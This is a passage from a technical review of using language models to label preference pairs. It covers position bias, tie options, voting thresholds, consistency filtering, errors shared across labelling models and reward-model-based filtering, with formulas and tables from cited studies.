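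Order also has a large effect on how models judge pairs of speech recordings. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) asked five models which of two recordings better fitted an instruction about speaking style, speed, emphasis, age or gender, and ran every pair in both orders. SpeechJudge-7B, which is fine-tuned to judge speech, was on average 29.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct recording came second. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B favoured the first recording on all five criteria.

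The direction of position bias can also depend on the prompt's layout. When Zarei and colleagues put the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. With the article last, those figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of model and layout, the model favoured the summary next to the article. No layout was best for all four models, so developers would have to measure the effect for their own labelling model and prompt.

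### Allowing ties

On its own, letting the labelling model call a tie often makes its labels less consistent across orderings, even though a model that sees no difference no longer has to choose between the two candidates. When Zarei and colleagues offered GPT-5-mini an "Equal" option in prompts that put the article first, its full reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but it called a tie in only one order on another 26.4%, which raised total inconsistency to 39.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose the option, yet its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8% when the prompt included it.

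The tie option worked better when the model judged each criterion separately and first wrote an analysis of each summary without naming a winner. Adding both the analysis and the tie option reduced total inconsistency by 44 to 65%. But the same summary then won in both orders in only 9 to 29% of comparisons, and most of the rest were ties in both orders. A labelling model can therefore be very consistent and still produce few usable labels, so developers need to report the share of pairs with a winner alongside the consistency rate.

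Audio models have the opposite problem and miss most ties. Jeon and colleagues included pairs in which both recordings fitted the requested style or neither did, so a tie was the correct answer. People recognised 85.3% of these ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash 18.0% and GPT-4o Audio 3.8%. If a developer relied on these models to identify ties, most equal pairs would reach the order check, which removes only those where the model's preference reverses when the recordings are swapped.

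### Rewording the prompt and reordering the rubric

To check consistency across prompts, developers write m versions of the instructions with the same meaning, query the labelling model with each, and keep the label if the same output wins every time. They first need to know how much the answers change when the prompt stays the same.

Zarei and colleagues measured both. They compared the runs with and without the tie option, counting only the queries on which the model picked a winner in both runs, and then repeated identical prompts three times. These are the results with the article last:

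| Model (November 2026) | Winner changed after rewording | Winner changed on an identical repeat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.4% | 1.6–2.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.3% | 4.1–4.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.8% | 11.2–12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 16.7% | 12.0–14.9% |

The wording caused nearly all the change for GPT-4o-mini. For the two reasoning models at the bottom, most of the change would have happened without rewording, so a reworded prompt is little more than another random sample.

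The order of items in a rubric, the list of criteria or score descriptions in the prompt, can also bias a model's labels. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score one text at a time and rotated the score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased model would pick each of the five positions 20% of the time. On one dataset of summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first.

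When one prompt covered several criteria, moving a criterion up or down the list also changed its average score, by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Scoring outputs one at a time therefore avoids bias from the order in which two outputs are shown, but not every effect of order.

These shifts change preference labels. With four responses per prompt, averaging over rotated score lists instead of using the standard list changed the top response on 15 to 41% of prompts. Telling the models to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

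A related remedy is to keep the criteria constant instead of varying them. Feng and colleagues suspected that models apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question, so they had the model write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair. This lowered order inconsistency on hard pairs by 16.1%, though a bad rubric would affect every label for that question.

### Sampling repeatedly and voting

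To check consistency across samples, developers send the same query K times and keep the label if at least t answers agree. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used K = 8 and t = 5 to label pairs of written solutions to mathematics problems. The labelling model, Qwen3-235B, had four options: the first is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are bad. This filter kept 77,657 of 90,970 pairs (85.4%).

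How strict such a rule is depends on the number of labels. If the model picks a given label with probability p on each query, the chance that this label gets at least t of K votes is

P = Σ C(K, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(K − j), summed over j from t to K,

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j queries out of K. Adding this up over all the labels gives the chance that pure guessing passes the filter:

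| Votes needed | Guessing between two labels | Guessing among four labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 73% | 11% |
| 6 of 8 | 29% | 1.7% |
| 7 of 8 | 7% | 0.2% |

The threshold of "at least 5 of 8" is reasonable for the four labels that Li, Zhou and colleagues used. With two labels, it rejects only a 4–4 split, so a developer who copied it for a choice between two outputs would filter out very little.

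Voting also does not remove a steady bias. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini changed its winner on about 2% of identical repeats but on 45.9% of pairs when the order changed, so eight samples in one order would usually all give the same slot as the winner. SpeechJudge-7B had the largest position bias of the five models, even though Jeon and colleagues took the majority of ten runs for each of its answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues randomised which solution came first. This stops the bias from favouring one source of solutions across the corpus, but individual labels can still be biased.

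A given number of queries helps more when developers spread them over different orders than when they repeat one order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that averaging over ten orders of the score list brought scores closer to human ratings. Repeating a single order ten times gave 8% of that improvement, while three different orders gave 70% and five gave 87%. Those runs used almost no randomness, so repeating an order was unlikely to help much, but the result agrees with the other evidence.

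A developer who splits eight samples evenly between the two orders should also count the votes for each order separately. Suppose a model picks the first slot 90% of the time, regardless of content. The expected vote is 4–4, but 48% of pairs get a 5–3 or wider split by chance and pass a 5-of-8 rule. Fewer than 1% pass if the same output has to win at least three of the four votes in each order.

### Comparing formats and looking for cycles

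If a model gives one output a higher score than another when judging each alone, it should also prefer that output in a direct comparison. On SAGE's easy pairs, the two methods agreed 77.7% of the time for GPT-5-Chat and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On hard pairs, agreement fell to 41.5% and 32.5%. Whole-number scores often tie, which may explain part of the disagreement, but a filter that required agreement would still discard most hard pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best order consistency of the 13 models in the main test despite this low agreement, so good results on one check don't imply good results on another.

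Another check needs no extra comparisons if the developer has already compared every pair of outputs for a prompt. The labels should form a ranking, possibly with ties, so any cycle means that at least one label is wrong. Feng and colleagues found the smallest number of labels they would have to change to get a valid ranking. This number is a lower bound on the number of errors, because correct labels would form a valid ranking.

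For Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard pairs, at least 4.1 of the 30 answers per question would have to change to make them all consistent. Most of these changes fix order inconsistency. The model was inconsistent on 25% of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs, and each needs at least one change, which leaves only about a third of a change per question for cycles. Zarei and colleagues also found few cycles after filtering by order. At most 1.7% of the triples with a consistent winner for all three pairs were cyclic. Checking for cycles is worthwhile because it uses answers already collected, but it removes little that the order filter has missed.

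### Combining several labelling models

Comparing labels from two models can reveal errors if the models make different ones. Suppose each model is right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of the agreed labels are right. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every pair, but only 80% of the labels are right. Real models fall between these cases.

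Agreement between models can be low even after correcting for position. Zarei and colleagues combined each model's verdicts from both orders into one and found kappas of 0.29 to 0.52 between models. A majority vote is less strict than requiring agreement, but it may not improve consistency much. A panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B was inconsistent on 24.5% of SAGE's hard pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member alone.

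Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-RRM*, used two labelling models to build a corpus of about 41,000 pairs of answers to questions about images, video and audio. For each pair, a stronger and a weaker generator answered the same question. The researchers did not assume that the stronger generator's answer was better. GPT-4o-mini and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro then each scored both answers from 0 to 10, gave a verdict of "A", "B" or "equal", and wrote reasons under five headings: fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety.

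A program reconciled the two sets of judgments:

- If both models picked the same winner, it kept the pair and averaged the scores. If their scores or reasons differed, it also merged the reasons.
- If they picked opposite winners, or either called a tie, it discarded the pair.
- It then removed near-identical answers, empty answers and refusals, pairs with two poor answers, incomplete reasons, and labels that contradicted their own scores or reasons.

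The main description of the method also excludes pairs when the two models' scores differ widely, but the detailed rules in the appendix keep those pairs if the verdicts match. Anyone reproducing the corpus would have to choose which version to follow.

The share of pairs that the process removed varied with the generators:

| Medium and generators | GPT-4o-mini ties | Doubao ties | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
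| Images: Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.8% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Images: Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3B | 11.5% | 2.4% | 16.6% |
| Video: Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3B | 10.9% | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| Audio: R1-AQA-7B and Qwen2-Audio-7B | 10.3% | 8.8% | 21.1% |
| Audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen2-Audio-7B | 11.7% | 8.3% | 26.6% |
| Audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 3B | 11.7% | 4.2% | 28.7% |

In the second row, GPT-4o-mini's ties alone account for at least two-thirds of the discarded pairs, since a tie from either model is enough to discard a pair. Doubao called ties about a fifth as often on the same pairs. The agreement check therefore largely measures how readily GPT-4o-mini calls a tie. For images and for audio, the discard rate was highest when the two generators were versions of the same model, whose outputs are probably closer in quality.

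Kong and colleagues do not describe querying either model with the answers in reverse order. Their notation puts the stronger generator's answer first. If the prompts did the same, two models that both favour the first answer would agree with each other and seem to recognise the better generator. Querying each model in both orders would have ruled this out, but would have raised the labelling queries from two to four per pair.

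In a check of 300 pairs, a majority of four human annotators agreed with 83% of the final labels. The study does not report this figure for GPT-4o-mini or Doubao alone, so it is unclear how much adding the second model improved the labels.

### Discarding, calling a tie or averaging

Once a pair has failed the order check, the developer can throw it away, train on it as a tie, or combine the two answers into a soft label, which records a degree of preference instead of a winner. One loss function covers the last two options:

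loss = −q × log sigmoid(r(X) − r(Y)) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(r(Y) − r(X)).

Here q is the strength of the preference for X. Setting q = 1 gives the ordinary loss with X preferred, and setting q = 0.5 treats the pair as a tie, which pushes the two scores together. The loss is smallest when X's score exceeds Y's by log(q / (1 − q)).

Suppose the labelling model gives X a 95% chance of being better when X comes first, but only 40% when it comes second. The winner changes, so the order filter discards the pair. Treating the pair as a tie would instead set the target gap to zero. Averaging the two probabilities gives q = 0.675 and a target gap of 0.73 points in favour of X. If position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in each direction, averaging the log-odds is more accurate and gives q = 0.78 and a gap of 1.27.

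Discarding inconsistent labels is the simplest choice, and it keeps labels that are no better than guesses out of the training data. It also removes data, mostly from hard pairs. At GPT-5-Chat's rate of inconsistency on SAGE's hard pairs, a developer would have to generate about 177,000 pairs and run 355,000 queries to keep 100,000 pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found earlier that low-confidence human labels were still worth keeping, which is a reason to hesitate before discarding, although people's errors may be less systematic than a model's.

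There is only weak evidence that reversals mean the outputs are equally good, which would justify calling the pair a tie. Zarei and colleagues measured how similar the summaries in each pair were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Reversed pairs averaged 0.876 and consistent pairs 0.868, a negligible difference. The gap was slightly larger between pairs that the models rated equal in both orders (0.893) and pairs with a winner in each order (0.865). Stable ties are therefore better candidates for tie labels than reversals are. A reversal may only mean that the model missed a real difference, and a tie label would then train the reward model to ignore that difference.

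The argument for averaging is that a reversed pair can still contain information, as in the example above. Voting across orders improved accuracy in the audio tests by Lin and colleagues, where the right answers were known. On one benchmark, Phi-4-Multimodal went from 43.2% correct with a single order to 48.6% with four orders and 51.5% with all 24. But averaging requires more than just a winner from each query. If the model answers only "X" in one order and "Y" in the other, the average is 0.5, the same as a tie.

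Developers can get finer-grained labels from the model's output probabilities, from several samples in each order, or from a rating of how strong the preference is. Zarei and colleagues used ratings from 1 to 3, so a strong preference for X in one order outweighed a slight preference for Y in the other. But a reward model may not make full use of these labels, just as Zhang and colleagues' text-only models failed to reflect disagreement among annotators.

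None of these studies trained reward models on the same corpus under all three treatments of inconsistent pairs (discarding them, labeling them as ties, and averaging across orderings), so the choice rests mainly on these arguments. Discarding pairs whose preference reverses is the safer default when new pairs are easy to obtain and the model returns only a winner. Averaging is more attractive when hard pairs are scarce and the model gives usable probabilities.

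## Why a consistent label can still be wrong

The argument for consistency filtering has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A labelling model's mistakes vary when it judges the same pair again.
2. Its correct judgments do not vary.
3. A label that survives repetition is therefore probably correct.

Consistency filtering throws away any correct labels that are inconsistent, which wastes money. It also keeps any wrong labels that are consistent, and these can't be identified from the output.

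The argument for consistency filtering comes from question answering, where a developer samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer. This works well when correct solutions all reach the same answer and mistakes are spread over many different ones. A preference pair has only one wrong label, so any two mistakes about the same pair produce the same label.

### One labelling model, two assumptions

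Suppose a labelling model picks the better output in 70% of pairs when shown each pair once. The developer then queries it with the two outputs in both orders and keeps the labels that match. How much this filtering improves accuracy depends on what causes the errors.

If the model labels 70% of pairs correctly in each pass and its errors in the two passes are independent, it is right both times on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and wrong both times on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The filter keeps both groups, which make up 58% of pairs, so 49/58 = 84.5% of the kept labels are correct.

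Suppose a model labels 70% of pairs correctly, with position deciding its answer on 25% of pairs and a stable judgment on the other 75%. The better output is equally likely to be in either slot, so the model gets half of the position-driven pairs right. These contribute 12.5 percentage points of its accuracy, and the stable pairs contribute the other 57.5. The filter drops pairs where the preferred output changes when the order is reversed, which removes every position-driven pair and no others. It keeps 75% of pairs, and 57.5/75 = 76.7% of the kept labels are correct.

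| | Independent errors | Position decides 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both passes | 49% | 57.5% |
| Wrong in both passes | 9% | 17.5% |
| Different answers (discarded) | 42% | 25% |
| Accuracy of kept labels | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| Share of the original errors that survive | 30% | 58% |

A third pass widens the accuracy gap between the two assumptions. If errors are independent, requiring three matching answers raises accuracy to 92.7% but keeps only 37% of pairs. Under the second assumption, a third pass changes nothing because all the remaining errors are persistent.

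Both results follow from one formula. Let a be the model's accuracy in a single pass, averaged over the two orders, and c the share of pairs on which the same output wins twice. If the model never calls a tie, exactly one of its two answers is right on each inconsistent pair. Those pairs therefore contribute (1 − c)/2 to its accuracy, and

accuracy of kept labels = [a − (1 − c)/2] / c.

For a given accuracy, the filter helps less when the labelling model is more consistent, and it does not help at all if c is 1.

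*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a large text-only study, tested Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The two models were about equally accurate, at 66.4% and 67.6%, but swapping the order of the answers changed Llama's verdict on 25.3% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini's on 38.0%. If neither model called ties, the formula puts accuracy after filtering at about 72% for Llama and 78% for GPT-4o-mini. Filtering would therefore leave more accurate labels from GPT-4o-mini, the less consistent model, although the developer would have to discard more pairs.

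### Mistakes that repeat

Norman and colleagues were mainly concerned with the difference between reliability (whether a model repeats its verdicts) and validity (whether the verdicts are right). In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three text benchmarks. They repeated queries at temperature 0 with response caching off, and also swapped the order of the answers.

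Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 models given both tests, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. It also had the largest position bias of all 21 models, choosing the option in its favored slot in about 69% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose the option in its favored slot 62.5% of the time.

Only these two models combined a reliability above 0.95 with a strong position bias, so repeatable models are not usually this biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias. Still, the study shows that repeatability alone is poor evidence of correctness, and that developers can't tell from repeated queries whether their model has a strong position bias.

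Position bias is easier to detect than other errors because swapping the order exposes it. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) looked at errors of any origin by having 53 students sample models 50 times on difficult science and mathematics questions. For 77% of the science results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Consistency still predicted correctness in every condition Ding tested, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

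Consistent errors may not become rarer as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if a model repeats it in its default answer and in all 15 random samples. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If labelling models follow the same pattern, a consistency filter will catch a shrinking share of their errors as they improve. The models in this study are now old and were answering questions rather than labelling preferences, so the results are a reason to check newer labelling models but don't predict how those models will behave.

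### Why reversing the order leaves other biases in place

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, give a formal account of what order reversal can recover. In their model, θ is the labelling model's preference for output A over output B, and β is its preference for the first slot. The log-odds that it picks A are

A shown first: 2θ + 2β
A shown second: 2θ − 2β.

The sum of the two divided by four is θ, and their difference divided by four is β. With only one order, the developer can't separate θ from β.

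The proof assumes that position is the labelling model's only bias. Suppose the model also favours longer outputs, which adds λ to its preference for A. The log-odds become 2(θ + λ) ± 2β, and the same calculation now returns θ + λ. No number of order swaps can separate the length bias λ from θ.

A length bias can help a wrong label pass the filter. Suppose B is slightly better than A, with θ = −0.5, and the position bias is β = 0.6. Without a length bias, the log-odds for A are 0.2 when it comes first and −2.2 when it comes second. The winner changes with the order, so the filter discards the pair. If A is also much longer, with λ = 1.5, the log-odds become 3.2 and 0.8, so A wins in both orders and the filter keeps the wrong label.

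The same applies to a misread picture. Swapping the answers would not have helped GPT-4V see the clock it overlooked in the VLFeedback example.

### How many errors survive: financial questions

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) directly measured how many errors pass a consistency filter. It tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, an exam on technical analysis of markets, and FinQA, where the answers are numbers calculated from financial tables. The task was answering text questions with known answers, not labelling preferences.

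They took 200 questions from each of the four sets and altered them in up to ten ways, with three variants for each. Some alterations changed the surface of the question, such as shuffling or relabelling the options, paraphrasing, and translating into Spanish, French or German. Others added true context or irrelevant text, or negated the question so that the correct answer changed. Each observation combined the model's answer to the original question with its answers to one set of variants, and counted as consistent if an agreement score reached 0.8. There were 23,170 observations:

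| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (kept) | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent (discarded) | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The filter reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of all errors were among the labels it kept. For 77.7% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

Filtering for consistency did help remove errors. The filter kept 89.7% of observations but only 60% of the errors. If consistency were unrelated to correctness, it would have kept about 89.7% of the errors too. An inconsistent answer was nearly six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one.

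The proportion of errors that survived was 48% for the first level of the analyst exam, 58% for the second, 60% for the technical-analysis exam and 83% for FinQA. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter that works on one kind of prompt will work as well on another.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova also argue that a stricter threshold would not help, because consistent errors fell only from 7.2% of observations at a threshold of 0.5 to 5.05% at a threshold of 1. The drop is small largely because of how consistency is scored. With four answers, a three-to-one split scores 0.59, so any threshold above 0.6 already requires all four to match. Their practical conclusion still holds, since no threshold can be stricter than unanimity, but the small drop is not separate evidence that the errors are deep-seated.

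The reported 77.7% share of identical errors may be too low. About 96% of the consistent errors had a perfect agreement score, which should mean that the answers were identical. But for one alteration, adding irrelevant text, the study reports 67 consistent errors and no identical answers. The two measures may have compared answers differently.

### The same test on images and video

*Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for a multimodal equivalent. Models compared two answers to a question about an image, in both orders, on 1,247 pairs from VL-RewardBench and 1,000 from Multimodal RewardBench. The paper reports how often a model chose the same answer both times and how often it was right both times. The difference between the two is how often it chose the wrong answer both times, and a filter that only checks whether the choice stays the same when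 the order is swapped would keep those pairs.

| Labelling model (2025) | Benchmark | Same winner twice | Wrong twice | Error rate before → after filtering | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | VL-RewardBench | 80.1% | 27.2% | 37.1% → 34.0% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | Multimodal RewardBench | 86.3% | 11.6% | 19.2% → 13.4% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VL-RewardBench | 88.8% | 19.2% | 24.6% → 21.6% | 78% |
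| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multimodal RewardBench | 92.5% | 10.5% | 14.2% → 11.4% | 74% |

An order filter would keep between 60 and 78% of the errors, at least as large a share as in the financial study. The first row is the most worrying, because the filter would discard a fifth of the pairs and one in three of the remaining labels would still be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more accurate and more consistent than GPT-4.1 on both benchmarks, but the filter would keep a larger share of its errors, as the formula predicts.

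These are 2025 models, and VL-RewardBench is meant to be hard, so an ordinary corpus labelled today should have fewer errors. The table also covers only order reversal. Rewording the prompt or adding a second labelling model might remove some of the errors it missed.

More sampling would probably not remove errors that persist when the two responses are shown in the opposite order. Jwa and colleagues took a majority vote over five GPT-4.1 samples. On VL-RewardBench, the vote was wrong in both orders on 27.3% of pairs, compared with 27.2% for single answers. On Multimodal RewardBench, the share rose slightly, from 11.6% to 12.2%.

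Jwa and colleagues' own method has the model judge inconsistent pairs again, using instructions that it revises as it goes. On VL-RewardBench, this raised the share of pairs that GPT-4.1 got right in both orders from 52.9% to 64.8%, a much better result than discarding the inconsistent pairs. But the method skips every pair that was consistent at first, so the 27.2% that were consistently wrong stay wrong. Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that these pairs can't be identified without correct labels.

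*MEDit-Bench* (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026) asked professional editors and Gemini 3 Pro to cut long videos into short ones that convey a given message, such as "The revenge of the white rabbit". Another Gemini model then compared the two edits. When the edits stayed in the same order, its verdicts matched between runs 83 to 87% of the time. But the order affected the verdicts, with the human edit winning 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and 20.2% when it came second.

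Averaging the two orders removes the effect of position, but the labelling model's overall preference was then the opposite of people's. The AI edits won 62.1% of the time with the model, while people shown a sample of the same edits preferred the human ones in 57% of their choices. The model may have favoured edits by a model from its own family, or it may have missed faults in the storytelling.

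Unanimity among the model's runs was only modest evidence of a correct label here. When the human edit always came first, the majority label from three runs matched the human preference in 59.9% of comparisons. The match rate rose to 66.1% when both the three runs and the human evaluators were unanimous. Some of that rise presumably comes from selecting the cases on which people agreed.

### Errors that models share

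A second labelling model helps only with errors that the two models don't share, and in the financial study they shared many. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova compared the models on 4,264 observations and expected about 45 shared errors if the models failed independently. They found 159 observations on which both models were consistently wrong, about 3.5 times as many. But the 45 appears to cover errors of every kind, and the models shared 282 of those, so a like-for-like ratio may be closer to six.

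Two unrelated models can make the same errors without sharing biases, because both will tend to fail on hard questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate the effects of shared bias and question difficulty. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people.

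Kohli then simulated models that had the same error rates at each level of difficulty but made errors independently. A majority vote of the simulated models was right about 94% of the time, while the real panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall when Kohli sorted the items into three levels, and 13.5% with ten. All nine real models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent.

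A formula from survey statistics expresses this as a number of effective votes. If k models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ].

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On a text preference benchmark, which is closer to preference labelling, the panel had 2.0 effective votes.

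*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result from a pipeline that labels product data for online shops. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families, so a developer gains more from adding a new family than from adding another prompt or a model from a family already in use. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed each of its members.

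Tan and colleagues also found little overlap between two models' self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They used this finding to build a better error detector that draws on a second model's internal activity. But their questions were open-ended, so two models could both be wrong and still give different answers, whereas two models that are both wrong about a preference pair must choose the same response. The overlap is therefore probably higher than 9.6% for preference labels.

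Multiple-choice questions are an intermediate case. Ding found 15 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, and the models chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Their general habits in choosing options would have led them to match only about 31% of the time. The sample is small, and Ding suspects that a few of the official answers are wrong. All these studies could have this problem, because a mistake in the reference answers looks exactly like an error that every model shares.

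Models can also agree with each other more often than with people even when there is little sign that they share errors. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas and gave the same verdict 82% of the time, while each matched human verdicts 64 to 65% of the time. But the models and the people picked opposite winners in no more than 10% of cases, and most of the other differences involved ties. Interpreting a high agreement rate between two labelling models therefore requires a comparison with people that counts ties separately.

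### What the filter is still worth

A developer could fairly reply that cutting errors by a third is worthwhile. In the financial study, the filter discarded about a tenth of the data and required some extra queries, but no human labour. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova accept that the filter improves the data it keeps, but they object to using it to certify the data's quality.

For preference labels, by contrast, discarding pairs whose winner reverses when the order is swapped removes one right label for every wrong one. This is still worthwhile when new pairs are easy to obtain, but it limits how much the filter can achieve. Based on the figures above, an order filter would cut GPT-4.1's error rate by 30% on Multimodal RewardBench but by only 8% on VL-RewardBench.

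The filter also changes the mix of errors. In the worked example with position bias, 12.5 of the 30 wrong labels in every 100 pairs came from position. These would have partly cancelled out in training because they favour neither output consistently. The other 17.5 came from stable misjudgments, and only these remain after filtering. If they have a common cause, such as a preference for longer answers, they all push the reward model in the same direction, and a larger corpus labelled the same way will contain proportionally more of them.

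The consistency rate doesn't measure how many such errors remain. A model that picks the same winner in both orders on 75% of pairs could be right on nearly all of those pairs or on barely half. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring the error rate of the kept data on a small sample with known answers before relying on a filter in a new field. Preference pairs seldom come with known answers, so people would need to label the sample.

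## Filtering labels with a trained reward model

A developer who already has some preference labels can check others without querying the labelling model again. They train a reward model on the labels they have and use it to score both outputs in each new pair. If the output labelled as preferred scores higher, they keep the pair. Otherwise they treat the label as disputed, and can discard the pair, reverse the label or have other models judge the pair again.

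The check is cheap, because the reward model gives each output one number and writes no text. It also avoids position bias, since the model never sees the two outputs side by side. And developers can repeat it:

```
train reward model R on the starting labels
repeat:
    score both outputs of every pair in a new dataset with R
    keep the labels that match R's scores
    relabel or discard the disputed pairs
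    add the result to the training data and retrain R
```

A reward model can find mistakes in labels like the ones it learned from if the mistakes are scattered, because scattered mistakes partly cancel out in training. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as favouring longer answers, the model learns the pattern and its predictions match the wrong labels.

Let e be the share of labels that are wrong, and let a(right) and a(wrong) be the shares of right and wrong labels that match the reward model's scores. Then

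error rate of kept labels = e × a(wrong) / [e × a(wrong) + (1 − e) × a(right)].

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and a reward model agrees with 85% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the labels it agrees with reduces the error rate to 10.5%. The error rate falls only if the model agrees with a smaller share of the wrong labels than of the right ones.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, scored published text-only preference datasets with an independent reward model, which agreed with only 70 to 80% of the labels in four of them. The other labels are not necessarily wrong, since people often agree with each other no more than this. The researchers used these scores and ratings of prompt quality to select pairs from five datasets. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks.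 Filtering on either signal alone did not work as well.

In an early multimodal version, Skywork-VL Reward, Wang and colleagues changed the answers instead of the labels. They trained a first reward model on about 200,000 pairs and used it to score the whole dataset. If a preferred answer scored low, or barely higher than the rejected one, they had GPT-4o write a new preferred answer. This widens the quality gap between the two answers, but it also removes hard pairs and may train the reward model to recognise GPT-4o's style.

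### How DT2IT-MRM builds its first corpus

In *DT2IT-MRM* (April 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used the full loop of training, filtering, relabelling and retraining. To build a corpus good enough to train the first filter, they took questions about single images from existing datasets that came with reference answers. The questions covered everyday photographs, charts, documents, science, mathematics and safety.

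For each question, one model picked at random from a pool of six wrote all the candidate answers. VLFeedback, by contrast, compared answers from different models, so a reward model could learn to prefer one model's style. Drawing both answers from the same model removes most of that stylistic cue.

GPT-5.2 then scored the candidates in two passes. In the first, it was given all the candidates for a question at once, along with the reference answer. It wrote its own answer to the question, assigned weights to six criteria (accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language quality, creativity and ethics), and scored each candidate from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A candidate's overall score is the weighted average of its six scores.

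When the candidates were all good or all bad, there was little to compare. If all scored low, a randomly chosen proprietary model wrote a better answer using the reference. If all scored high, the original model answered again from a deliberately degraded image. This produces natural mistakes in the model's own style, unlike inserted errors, which reward models learn to spot. The better answers come from another model, so they reintroduce some difference in style.

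In the second pass, GPT-5.2 scored each candidate alone. The researchers kept a pair only if the same answer scored higher in both passes, which left 337,000 pairs. This filter is the format check described earlier, with a reference answer added.

They added 133,000 pairs based on human judgments of generated pictures. The reward model scores text, so they turned each judgment into a question about which of two pictures better fits a prompt. The two possible answers were sentences such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2", and the human label determined which one was preferred. An earlier method had scored the prompt as if it were an answer to each picture. With 50,000 pairs each, the new method reached 63.1% overall accuracy and the earlier one 53.0%.

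DT2IT-MRM's starting corpus had 470,000 pairs, and people had labelled 28% of them, so the system used some human annotation even before the loop began.

### Flipping, filtering and relabelling

The loop then screened five open datasets. VLFeedback, RLAIF-V and POVID came in the first round, and WildVision-Battle and MM-RLHF in the second. Each went through three steps:

1. Several reward models scored every pair, and the researchers combined the results into an estimate of how strongly the models favoured the labelled winner. A negative value meant that they favoured the other output. The researchers reversed the labels of the half of these pairs with the most negative values.
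2. Their own reward model scored every pair, including the reversed ones. If its scores matched the label, the pair stayed.
3. Several multimodal models compared the outputs in each disputed pair, in both orders. The majority decided the label, and ties led to the pair being dropped.

For example, if the voting models disagreed with the labels of 2,000 pairs, step 1 would reverse 1,000 of those labels and leave the other 1,000 for the later steps. Only disputed pairs need the expensive queries in step 3.

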